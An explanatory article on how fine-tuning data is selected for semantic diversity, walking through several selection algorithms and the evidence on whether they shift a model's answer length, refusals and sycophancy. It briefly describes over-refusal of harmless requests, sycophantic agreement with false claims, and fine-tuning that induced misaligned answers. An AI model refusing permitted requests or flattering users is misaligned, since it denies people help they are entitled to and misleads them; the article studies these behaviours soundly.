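# Selecting training data for semantic diversity and its effect on style, refusal and sycophancy

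## What choosing fine-tuning data can change

A large language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Many then add preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The collections of SFT examples are large, and developers often train on only a small part of them. Many methods for choosing that part aim for semantic diversity, meaning that the chosen examples should differ widely in meaning. Researchers have only begun to measure whether this diversity also keeps the model's manner steady (how long its answers are, what it refuses and how readily it agrees with the user).

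An SFT example might pair the prompt "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old" with a friendly answer of four sentences. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that this answer becomes more probable, token by token. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods, give the loss for one example, the quantity that training reduces, as

loss = − Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the response.

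The prompt's tokens serve as context and add nothing to the sum. The formula does not separate the content of the response from its style. The target includes the friendly tone, the length and the lack of bullet points as well as the biology, so anyone who picks examples by subject also picks a style of answering.

### Pools, budgets and selectors

The candidate pool is the full set of examples from which developers choose. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, rebuilt the pools behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two families of models with public fine-tuning data. The Tülu 2 pool held 5.8 million examples, most of them from two source collections. The human-curated mixture for the released model held 326,000 examples, under 6% of the pool's size. The budget is the limit on the size of such a selection, measured in examples or tokens, and the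 selector is the rule or algorithm that fills it. Qin and colleagues divide a selector into a score for each example and a sampling rule that uses the scores to choose a subset, for instance by taking the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out.

If each selector has a budget of 10,000 examples, one that keeps long answers also gets more training text. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) therefore count the budget in tokens in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, a preprint that compares selectors by the behaviour of the resulting models.

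People select fine-tuning data because training costs money and large pools contain redundant and incorrect examples. Qin and colleagues list three hoped-for benefits: less noise, a better balance between common and rare examples, and faster training. But selection can itself take enough compute to cancel the saving. *Chasing Random*, a 2024 comparison of selection strategies, found that selecting often cost more than fine-tuning on everything. Ivison and colleagues lacked the compute to run one well-known method, LESS, on their 5.8 million examples, because it needs three passes of gradient computation over the whole pool.

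A program that selects texts with varied meanings must measure how similar any two texts are. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts, so that similar texts lie close together. *Computing Embeddings*, part of the documentation for the widely used Sentence Transformers software library, gives an example with three sentences, each converted to a list of 384 numbers. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" share hardly any words but have a similarity of 0.67, on a scale where a text scores 1 with itself. "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10 with the first weather sentence and 0.14 with the second. A program choosing two of the three for diversity would keep the stadium sentence and drop one of the weather sentences. Semantic diversity is how widely the chosen examples vary in meaning, measured by embeddings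 or by labels of meaning. Topic coverage is how fully they represent the subjects and tasks in the pool.

Selectors fall into a few families. Random selection keeps the pool's mixture on average, so it serves as the baseline. Loss-based selectors score each example by how poorly the model predicts its response, and typically keep those it predicts worst. Quality-based selectors rank responses by quality, often as judged by another language model. Diversity-based selectors choose examples from across embedding space or from different clusters of similar examples. Influence-based selectors estimate how much training on an example would help with some target, commonly by comparing gradients, the directions in which examples would move the model's parameters.

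In practice, selectors can combine methods from different families. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes an influence-based selector with a diversity constraint, and reports that training on 10% of the data matched or beat training on all of it. This result alone doesn't show that the diversity constraint helped. Random selection is also hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested selectors by having them choose 10,000 examples at a time from each of two large, varied pools, and no method consistently beat random selection by more than one point on average.

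Developers can select data once, before training starts, or repeatedly during training, which is called online selection. At each step of online selection, the program draws a batch of candidates, scores them and updates the model on some of them. The main experiments in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) use 64 of 128 candidates, and those in *PRISM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use 8 of 16. Scores that depend on the model change as it learns, so an example that counted as hard early on may count as easy later. A diversity rule that sees only 16 candidates can spread its choices only over those 16, which is much weaker than covering the whole pool. Zeng and colleagues study online selection, so their findings may not carry over to a subset fixed in advance. In a companion paper, *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026),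 the same three researchers argue that a selector that looks strong at one stage of training can increase forgetting at later stages.

Most researchers in this literature evaluate selectors by task scores. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on general knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and programming. Ivison and colleagues use seven tests, including one of general chat. None of these tests counts refusals or sycophantic answers, so two selectors could get the same scores on all of them and still produce assistants that behave differently.

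### Style, refusal and sycophancy

Style is how a model presents an answer, including its length. One model might answer a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with "100 °C". Another might give the same figure under a heading, then add three bullet points on air pressure and an offer of further help.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need to be measured separately, because a single refusal rate would hide the difference. Most developers want a model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a stuck computer process, presumably because of the word "kill". Zeng and colleagues therefore measure the two separately, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a study of whether models can describe their own behaviour, likewise uses one dataset of harmless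 requests and another of harmful ones. Many safety studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. For example, a model may agree with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures three forms of sycophancy. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back, or side with whatever political or philosophical opinion the user has just expressed. It may also protect the user's self-image, for example by absolving a user whom other people judged to be in the wrong.

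These behaviours apparently do not change together, so a test of one cannot stand in for tests of the others. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes training interventions that substantially raised or lowered sycophancy, but the same models' refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests did not consistently change with it. A selector that does not affect refusal may therefore still change sycophancy.

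The same properties exist in the training data, where researchers call them behavioural attributes. A response in the pool may be long, refuse a request, hedge or accept a false premise. The enrichment ratio is an attribute's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool. If 10% of the pool's responses are refusals and 15% of the selected ones are, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that selection did not change the attribute's share.

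Some of the evidence on these behaviours, including *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), comes from preference optimisation, in which each prompt has two responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. With both methods the model learns from a contrast between responses, whereas an SFT example has a single response to imitate. A finding about which pairs to select is therefore only indirect evidence about which SFT examples to select.

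### Three claims about diversity

Fine-tuning changes a model whichever examples go in. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, point out that even harmless data often weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests and its truthfulness. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its former self would mix that general effect with the effect of the selector. Zeng and colleagues instead compare it with a model trained on a random subset under the same budget:

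drift = behaviour after training on the selected data − behaviour after training on a random subset of equal size.

They compute this difference for each behaviour separately and keep its sign. Behavioural drift has this meaning from here on.

The strong claim about diversity is that a model trained on a semantically diverse subset behaves much like one trained on the whole pool. If this is true, drift in length, both kinds of refusal and sycophancy should be about as small as the difference between two models trained on random subsets. The intuition is that a subset covering every region of the pool should include the short answers, refusals and corrections of mistaken users found there.

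The weak claim is that diversity only balances the topics. The subset contains a fair share of coding, medicine and poetry, but the selector may still have kept the longer or more agreeable answers within each topic, which would shift the model towards giving such answers. Zeng and colleagues pose nearly this choice as one of their research questions.

A third possibility is that diversity changes behaviour itself. "Balancing" can mean either preserving the pool's topic shares or making them more even. A random sample already preserves them on average, and a diversity-based selector can guard against chance deviations in a small sample. But many such selectors also make the shares more even. Qin and colleagues count this among the aims of selection, which reduces the number of common and similar examples and increases the number of rare ones. Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains 200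 refusals (2%) that sit together in embedding space. If a selector sorts the pool into 20 clusters, one containing exactly these refusals, and draws equally from each, refusals will make up 5% of the selected data, an enrichment ratio of 2.5. This would happen even though no one asked for a more cautious model and the selector didn't measure caution.

Ivison and colleagues drew random samples of 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 in two ways, once in proportion to the pool and once with equal numbers from each source collection. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely differed (45.8 against 45.4), but on AlpacaEval, a chat test, the proportional sample scored 18.4 and the sample with equal numbers from each source scored 33.2. This hints that the balance of sources can greatly affect the quality of a model's open-ended answers, although balancing sources is cruder than spreading examples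 over embeddings, and a chat score mixes the substance of an answer with its style.

### Staying near the pool is not the same as behaving well

Suppose the strong claim held without exception. A diverse subset would then reproduce the pool's behaviour faithfully, bad habits included.

Yang and colleagues followed three open model families through every major stage of training and ran three sycophancy tests at each. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference optimisation, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. For Tülu 3, the rate of flattering or face-saving answers in the social test rose from 47.5% before SFT to 74.5% after it, though the size of that increase is uncertain because the model before SFT received a plainer form of prompt. Tülu 3 also gave up correct answers under pressure somewhat less often after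 SFT (50.9% against 59.0%). But a selector with zero drift on a pool like this one would presumably leave the flattery unchanged.

Developers also cannot always detect unwanted behaviour by reading the training examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every example was appropriate in its own setting, yet fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The models had carried a behaviour into a context where it did not belong. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers who read ordinary-looking datasets picked out an induced behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

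Drift can also be an improvement. For example, most developers would welcome a model that refuses more harmful requests than one trained on randomly selected data. Bach and colleagues deliberately make their training data differ from the pool by leaving out the examples with the largest gradients, which did the most damage to safety behaviour in their experiments. They report that the resulting models kept more of their original safety behaviour while achieving competitive task performance.

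## How selection methods measure and pursue diversity

In a toy pool of five examples, the embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. The first three form one group of similar examples and the last two form another, and the budget allows two or three picks. Most people would pick from both groups. The algorithms below usually do too, but they differ in which members they pick because each defines diversity by a different formula.

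Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most methods compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. On the line, a short distance corresponds to high similarity.

### Edges and centres

Farthest-first traversal starts from any example. It then repeatedly adds the example that lies farthest from its nearest pick:

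next pick = the x with the largest value of min distance(x, s), where the minimum runs over every pick s so far.

Starting at 0, the algorithm adds 10. It then adds the example at 2, because that one is 2 away from its nearest pick, while the examples at 1 and 9 are each 1 away from theirs.

Farthest-first selection is a fast approximate solution to the k-centre problem, which asks for k examples with the smallest possible covering radius. The covering radius is the largest distance between any example in the pool and its nearest pick. Picking 0 and 10 gives a radius of 2, because the example at 2 is 2 away from 0. Picking 1 and 9 would reduce the radius to 1. The farthest-first radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one. Suppose the method has made k picks and the radius is r. Those picks and the farthest remaining example make k + 1 examples that are all at least r apart.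 In the best possible solution, at least two of them must have the same nearest centre, and at least one of those two is r/2 or more from it, so the smallest possible radius is at least r/2.

*Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 use of the k-centre problem in active learning, where researchers choose which unlabelled examples to label. DiverseEvol, a 2023 method for selecting fine-tuning data, similarly picks examples that are distant from those it has already chosen, and repeats the process.

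Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, built their selector, QDIT, on it. They score a subset A as

d(A) = Σ max sim(a, v), where the sum runs over every example v in the pool and the maximum over every a in A.

Each example in the pool therefore adds to the score its similarity to its closest representative. If similarity on the line is 10 minus the distance, the pair 1 and 9 scores 47 out of a possible 50, as does the pair 1 and 10, while the pair 0 and 10 scores 46. Under facility location, choosing the middle of the left-hand group thus scores higher than choosing its edge.

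Checking every subset of a large pool is infeasible, so QDIT adds one example at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most. On the line, it first adds 2, which has the smallest total distance to the other examples, and then either 9 or 10. It ends with a score of 46, just short of the best. This greedy selection works well because d is submodular, meaning that an example adds less the more the subset already covers. For such functions, greedy selection always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible score, and Bukharin and colleagues note that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more.

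The two methods also treat outliers differently. Farthest-first would select a page of garbled text early because it resembles nothing else in the pool. In facility location, adding that page improves little beyond its own term of the sum, whereas adding a typical example from a crowded region improves many terms.

Bukharin and colleagues checked whether their formula matches an intuitive idea of diversity. They selected 3,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000, and extracted the main verb and first noun of each instruction ("write" and "story", for instance). Facility location produced more distinct verb–noun pairs than random selection and spread the examples more evenly over them. Selecting by quality alone produced fewer distinct pairs. Facility location therefore does not reproduce the pool's proportions, even though its formula measures how well the subset represents the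 pool.

### Equal shares for clusters

A clustering algorithm sorts the pool into groups of nearby embeddings, and the selector then draws from each group. On the line, this method would presumably find the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {9, 10} and take one example from each. Within a cluster, the selector can draw at random, take the member closest to the centre or take the one with the highest quality score.

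If the selector draws equal numbers from k clusters in a pool of n examples, it multiplies the share of a cluster by

n / (k × size of the cluster).

Clusters smaller than the average gain, like the imagined cluster of refusals, and larger ones lose.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, embedded 117,000 instructions with a small sentence encoder, compressed the embeddings to five dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions of at least 20 examples. This gave about 2,000 clusters, averaging fewer than 60 examples each. They then sampled evenly from a fixed number of clusters and used that number as their measure of diversity. The measure depends on the clustering settings, since a larger minimum size would merge small clusters into broader ones. The selection method also does nothing to keep the examples within a cluster varied.

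### Determinants

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets that favours subsets with dissimilar members. It starts from a matrix L that holds the similarity of every pair of examples. The probability of a subset Y is proportional to det(L_Y), the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to Y. For two examples with similarity s, and with 1 on the diagonal, the determinant is

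1 − s².

Two identical examples give a determinant of 0, so a determinantal point process (DPP) never picks both. For larger subsets, the determinant grows with the volume that the examples' vectors span, which shrinks when the vectors point in similar directions.

Wang and colleagues compute similarity as exp(−γ × distance²). With γ = 0.1, the determinant is 0.18 for the points 0 and 1 on the line, 0.55 for 0 and 2, and almost 1 for 0 and 10. The best set of three is 0, 2 and 10, the same as with farthest-first. γ controls how close two examples must be to incur a large penalty. At γ = 1, even the neighbours 0 and 1 have a determinant of 0.86, so the penalty for taking both is small. Wang and colleagues need this kind of similarity because, with plain dot products, any subset with more members than the embedding has dimensions gets a determinant of zero. They wanted 10,000 examples, and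 one of their embeddings has 768 dimensions.

Finding the most probable subset of a given size is again infeasible for large pools, so their selector repeatedly adds the example that most increases the logarithm of the determinant.

The same calculation yields a measure of how diverse a whole dataset is. Wang and colleagues compare a dataset of N examples with N random directions in the same space, which serve as a maximally diverse reference:

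log determinant distance = (1/N) × log(det R / det L),

where R is the similarity matrix of the random directions. A dataset close to 0 is about as spread out as chance allows. By this measure, datasets with instructions from many real users were more diverse than those with less human involvement, and using a language model to make instructions more complex also increased diversity.

### Filters against near-duplicates

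The simplest approach goes through the pool in some order and skips any example too close to one it has already kept. With a minimum distance of 1.5 on the line, reading from left to right, the filter keeps 0, skips 1, keeps 2 and 9, and skips 10. The order matters a good deal, because if 1 came first, the filter would reject both 0 and 2 and keep only two examples, even if the budget allowed three.

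Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) popularised this approach in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* with their selector DEITA, which includes a step called the Repr Filter. DEITA ranks the pool by a score, works down from the top and adds an example if d, its closeness to its nearest neighbour among those already selected, is below 0.9. Here d only makes sense as a similarity, although the paper calls it a cosine distance, because a rule that selected examples at small distances would collect near-duplicates.

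The selector in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) still uses this filter. It admits an example only if

max cos(f(x), f(s)) < 0.9, where the maximum runs over every example s already admitted,

and f(x) is the embedding of the prompt. The novelty lies in the score that sorts the pool, which comes up below.

A threshold of 0.9 removes little beyond close paraphrases, at least with some encoders. The two weather sentences from the Sentence Transformers documentation, which have a similarity of 0.67, would both pass. The filter also stops once it fills the budget, so it may never reach most of the pool. If the points at 0 and 2 had the two highest scores on the line and the budget were two, it would take both and nothing from the right-hand group. Bukharin and colleagues similarly found that minimum-distance rules do not necessarily increase diversity much and work more like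 deduplication. A subset without near-duplicates may still leave whole regions of the pool unrepresented.

### Labels instead of distances

Label-based methods describe each example by a set of tags. InsTag (2023) used ChatGPT to tag instructions by meaning and intention, and its developers then trained a smaller model to do the tagging. Liu and colleagues write its diversity rule as

admit x if |T_S ∪ T_x| > |T_S|,

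where T_S is the set of all tags in the subset so far and T_x the set of tags on the new example. An example gets in if it brings at least one new tag. If 0, 1 and 2 on the line had the tag "poetry" and 9 and 10 the tag "algebra", the rule would admit the first example of each kind that it came across and then stop, since no further example could add a tag. It also treats "fiction" and "story writing" as no more closely related than "fiction" and "algebra".

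*MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for maximising information gain, addresses both limitations. It treats labels as points in a network and links those with similar wording. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a story in which the Pokémon character Pikachu has trouble breathing is labelled "story write" and "medical advice". The request therefore counts towards both subjects, whereas an embedding would give it a single position.

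MIG works in four steps:

1. Each example gives its quality score, as an amount of "information", to each of its labels.
2. Each label passes part of this information on to linked labels. The share that goes from label p to label q is α·w_pq / (1 + α·Σ w_pk), where w_pq is the strength of their link, the sum runs over all links of p, and α sets how much information spreads. With α = 1 and a single link of strength 0.8, 44% passes to the neighbour.
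3. The value of a subset is Σ φ(information on the label), summed over all labels. The function φ always rises, but ever more slowly.
4. The selector repeatedly adds the example that raises this value most.

The slowing function φ produces the diversity. If φ is the square root and we ignore the links, an example with a quality score of 1 adds 1 to the value when its label is empty, but only 0.24 when the label already holds 4 units. An example would need a quality score of 5 to add 1 on that fuller label. So MIG can select an unusually good example on a subject it has already covered, which InsTag's rule does not allow unless the example brings a new tag.

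Labels also make selection faster, because the program does not have to compare pairs of embeddings. Bukharin and colleagues reported that, with several shortcuts, QDIT could select from millions of examples within a few hours. Chen and colleagues still consider pairwise comparisons impractical for large datasets, and report that MIG cut selection time more than a hundredfold on the Tülu 3 pool.

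### Instruction, response or gradient

None of these formulas specifies which part of an example to embed. The choice matters for behaviour because length, refusal and flattery are properties of the response. Li and colleagues observe that earlier work mainly diversified instructions, although a model in SFT learns to produce only the responses. Varied instructions may bring varied responses, but a selector that diversifies only instructions doesn't check whether they do. In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues mention an exception, a 2024 selector called CaR that clusters instruction–response pairs.

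| Method | What it compares | How it picks | How quality enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDIT (2023) | Embedding of the instruction | Greedy facility location | Weighted sum with the gain in coverage |
| DEITA (2023) | "The sentence", encoded by the model LLaMA-1 13B | Similarity threshold | Sorts the pool before the filter |
| InsTag (2023) | Tags on the instruction | Admits examples with a new tag | Gives priority to examples with more tags |
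| CaR (2024) | Embedding of the instruction–response pair | Draws from each cluster | Takes the top-ranked members of each cluster |
| DPP selection (2024) | Instruction embedding, Llama embedding or gradient | Greedy determinant | Weighted sum of logarithms |
| Token-level selection (2025) | Tokens of the response | Favours tokens with few occurrences so far | No score |
| MIG (2025) | Labels such as task and subject | Greedy information gain | Sets how much an example adds to its labels |
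| In-context influence (2026) | Embedding of the prompt | Similarity threshold | Sorts the pool before the filter |

When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA-1 13B with a dedicated sentence encoder, the results became much more sensitive to the threshold. They speculate that the representation from the model they were about to train captures meaning and also features of the data that matter for training.

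Wang and colleagues compare examples by their gradients. They compute each gradient from the response, given the instruction, so the response affects the comparison directly. A full gradient has billions of numbers, so they compress it with random projections that approximately preserve distances. They also scale every gradient to the same length. In their early trials, methods that chose examples with spread-out, unscaled gradients favored short responses and examples with very large gradients.

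The response-level alternative in *From Macro to Micro* uses token counts instead of embeddings. It splits every response with the tokenizer of the model to be trained, then counts how often each distinct token occurs in the pool. Li and colleagues set aside tokens that occur more than 500 times, which are mostly articles, prepositions, numbers and common word endings, and tokens that occur fewer than 10 times, which tend to be names, loanwords or typing errors. They argue that the remaining tokens carry most of the meaning, and their method tries to represent these evenly.

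An average response contains more than 20 such mid-frequency tokens, compared with one cluster or about four tags per example, so the program cannot simply draw an equal number of examples for each token. It uses two algorithms:

- **Pruning** sets the level of diversity for an experiment. It repeatedly removes the response with the most tokens that occur in no other response, until only the intended number of distinct tokens remains.
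- **Sampling** fills the budget. It first adds whichever response covers the most tokens still missing from the subset. Once the subset contains every token, it ranks the remaining responses by score = Σ 1 / (count of the token so far + α), summed over the distinct mid-frequency tokens in the response, and adds the top batch. Here α is a small positive constant.

A response with many underrepresented tokens gets a high score. The score is a sum, so a longer response will usually score higher than a shorter one with similar vocabulary.

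Li and colleagues also apply clustering and tagging to responses, which gives them six strategies, with three levels of detail for instructions and the same three for responses. But in their main experiments, they replaced the original responses with new ones written by a single model to keep quality even. This makes the comparison of strategies cleaner, but it probably also removed much of the variation in manner that a real pool contains, so "response diversity" in those experiments is mostly diversity of vocabulary and content.

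### Adding a quality score

Few selectors pursue diversity alone, since a varied subset can include many poor answers. QDIT combines the two aims in a joint objective. At each step it adds the example a with the highest value of

(1 − α) × (increase in d(A) from adding a) + α × q(a),

where q(a) is a quality score and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only coverage counts, and at α = 1 the selector just takes the examples with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues do something similar with the DPP and maximise

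λ × Σ log q + (1 − λ) × log det K,

where the sum runs over the examples in the subset, K is their similarity matrix and λ is the weight on quality.

On the line, suppose that QDIT runs with α = 0.5 and has already selected the point 2. Adding either 9 or 10 would increase coverage by 14, so the quality score decides between them. If QDIT selects 10, then adding 9 next would increase coverage by 1, while adding 0 or 1 would increase it by 2. QDIT will still select 9, a near-duplicate of 10, if its quality score is more than one point above those of 0 and 1.

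DEITA allows no such exchange. It multiplies a score for the complexity of the instruction by a score for the quality of the response, sorts the pool by the product and then applies the filter. With a minimum distance of 1.5, selecting the example at 10 excludes the one at 9, however good it is, but 10 is selected first only because it has the higher score. CaR reaches the same result by taking the best-ranked members of each cluster, and in MIG the better of two examples with the same labels adds more information. All these methods use diversity to limit how many similar examples are selected, and the quality score to choose among them.

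The meaning of "quality" varies from one selector to another. For *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, a good example is one that helps the model with related tasks. The selector finds the 32 nearest neighbours of each candidate, sorts them into five clusters and keeps the most complex instruction from each as a test. It measures how hard each test is as

difficulty = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone,

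where perplexity is higher the less well the model predicts a text. It then shows the model the candidate as a worked example and records how far the difficulty falls. The final score averages these falls over the five tests, with more weight on tests that resemble the candidate less. Diversity thus enters twice, through the choice of tests and through the 0.9 filter at the end.

Other quality scores are closer to a judgement of style. To build DEITA's quality score, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite responses five times to make them more helpful, deeper, more creative and more detailed. ChatGPT then ranked and scored the versions, and they trained a smaller model to predict its scores. Between two similar examples, DEITA will therefore tend to keep the one with the more elaborate answer. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler quality score, the number of tokens in the response, with a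 weight of λ = 0.9. Among examples with similar gradients, that selector favours the longest answer.

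## What diversity-based selection has been shown to improve

Selecting data by quality scores alone produces a less varied subset, and a model trained on it may fail on requests unlike its training examples. Reducing these failures is the best-supported benefit of selecting for diversity. Bukharin and colleagues measured how much QDIT, which combines facility location with a quality score, reduces them.

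They fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on subsets of five pools. From each of three large pools they selected 10,000 examples: UltraChat (1.3 million machine-generated conversations), LMSYS-Chat (1 million conversations between real users and chatbots) and a mixture of 270,000 examples. They took 3,000 from Alpaca and 1,000 from Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by company employees. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, which gave

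winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons,

so a score of 1 means that the two models did equally well. A reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness supplied a second score. For the worst case, Bukharin and colleagues averaged this reward over the 10% of test prompts on which each model scored lowest.

Compared with quality selection, QDIT raised the average reward by 1.5% and the lowest tenth of rewards by 5.2%, while the highest rewards changed little. The winning score rose by 4.2% overall and by 6.3% on the hardest tenth of prompts. However, QDIT's winning score on the hardest tenth was slightly below that of quality selection on the 270,000-example mixture (0.973 against 0.989) and slightly below that of random selection on Alpaca (0.924 against 0.931).

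The quality score accounts for about four-fifths of QDIT's average advantage over random selection. Averaged over the five pools, the lowest-tenth reward was 2.21 with random selection, 2.83 with quality selection and 2.97 with QDIT. This split may understate diversity's contribution, because the rewards and the quality scores for four of the pools came from the same kind of reward model, apparently the same one. On Alpaca, where ChatGPT supplied the quality scores, quality and diversity contributed about equally, with rewards of 2.11 for random selection, 2.31 for quality selection and 2.51 for QDIT.

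Quality and diversity also compete. Performance was typically best when α, the weight on quality, was between 0.5 and 0.9, and it dropped significantly at 0.1, where diversity dominates. The experiments therefore support adding diversity to a quality score, but they don't show that diversity is good by itself. On UltraChat, two other ways of adding diversity, a similarity threshold and equal shares from each cluster, did slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the lowest tenth of scores.

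Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a diverse subset is more likely to contain something close to each test prompt. For example, one test prompt was a request for help with a short video. The nearest example in the quality-based subset was unrelated, and the model trained on that subset repeated the user's requirements. The QDIT subset included a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. QDIT subsets contained the closer match more often in all the experiments, though Bukharin and colleagues concede that the improvement is hard to attribute directly to this.

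### Diversity against random selection

A random subset of a varied pool is already varied, so it is harder to beat than a subset narrowed by quality scores. Liu and colleagues compared random selection with InsTag's tag rule and DEITA's similarity filter, using each to choose 6,000 training examples for LLaMA-1 13B. One pool combined 300,000 relatively complex, high-quality examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The other held 100,000 lower-quality examples with more redundancy. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. On the better pool, random selection scored 5.82, InsTag's tag rule 6.10 and DEITA's similarity filter 6.17. On the weaker pool, they scored 4.34, 4.46 and 4.68 respectively.

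Liu and colleagues conclude that diversity plays a key role, but their random baseline is unstable. In their tests of complexity and quality, random selection of 6,000 examples from the weaker pool scored 4.93, higher than either diversity method. That score is 0.59 above the random score in their diversity test, a larger difference than the 0.34 gain from the filter.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from diversity. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the filter works through a pool already sorted by complexity and quality, while the random baseline does not have this advantage. The full DEITA selector sorts the pool the same way, yet it scored 6.46 with the same model, pool and budget, so the two experiments probably differed in some way.

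Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of selecting data with a determinantal point process (DPP) depended on the pool they selected from. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 of 50,000 examples and used AlpacaEval to measure how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model (the win rate). When they selected from Alpaca, the win rate was 18% with random selection and 26% with a DPP using scaled gradients, compared with 21% for training on all 50,000 examples. A DPP using embeddings instead of gradients reached only 20–22%. When they selected from UltraChat, which is more diverse by their measure, the win rate was 57% with random selection and 58% with the DPP using scaled gradients.

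Choosing the longest responses did much better, with win rates of 39% on Alpaca and 64% on UltraChat. This was the largest gain from any single criterion, and on UltraChat it matched training on the whole dataset. Adding the DPP to the length criterion raised the win rate on Alpaca to 41% but did not change it on UltraChat. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher when it acts as judge, so these win rates partly reflect length.

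Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* by leaving out quality scores. They drew 10,000 examples at a time from the three datasets in DEITA's better pool, and repeated each strategy at least three times with LLaMA-3-8B and twice with Qwen-2.5-7B. The combined score in the table is the sum of the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the mean.

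| Selector | MT-Bench, LLaMA | AlpacaEval, LLaMA | Combined, LLaMA | Combined, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| DEITA's similarity filter | 6.17 | 72.57 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Facility location | 6.21 | 75.91 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Farthest-first | 6.33 | 75.30 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Equal shares for clusters | 6.33 | 75.46 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 | 1.55 | not reported |

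All the established diversity methods beat random selection on Qwen. On LLaMA, three of them beat it slightly and DEITA's filter did worse. The selectors also ranked differently on the two models, so a developer could not safely use results on one model to choose a selector for another. NovelSelect, which Yang and colleagues designed themselves, is the only selector in the table that clearly beat random selection on both tests.

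### Predicting performance from diversity

A diversity score that predicted model performance would let developers compare datasets before training on them. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.85 between instruction-following performance and their log determinant distance, which is smaller for more diverse datasets. They compared different public datasets, most of them sampled down to 50,000 examples. These datasets also differ in who or what wrote the responses, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of diversity.

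Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing diversity measures on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. They scored each measure by averaging its Pearson (linear) and Spearman (rank-order) correlations with the combined performance score. On LLaMA, facility location reached 0.77 and log determinant distance 0.68. Vocabulary measures had weak negative correlations. They also saw that distance-based measures undervalued subsets that followed the dense regions of the pool, while coverage measures undervalued subsets whose members lay far apart.

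Their own measure, NovelSum, tries to account for both. It adds up the novelty of every example in a dataset, with

novelty(x) = Σ (1 / rank of y) × density(y)^0.5 × distance(x, y),

where the sum runs over every other example y in the dataset. The rank is 1 for the nearest neighbour of x, 2 for the next, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density of y is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to its 10 nearest neighbours in the whole pool.

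In the toy pool on a line, the novelty of 0 relative to 2 and 10 is 2/1 + 10/2 = 7 without the density term. If we calculate density from two neighbours instead of ten, the point at 2 has density 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 and the point at 10 has density 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9. Weighting each term by the square root of its density changes the novelty to 0.58 × 2 + 0.33 × 5, or about 2.8. The density term makes a given distance count for more in a crowded region. Yang and colleagues want this because mathematics and code examples lie close together in embedding space even when each contains something new to learn. NovelSelect repeatedly adds the example with the greatest novelty relative to those already selected.

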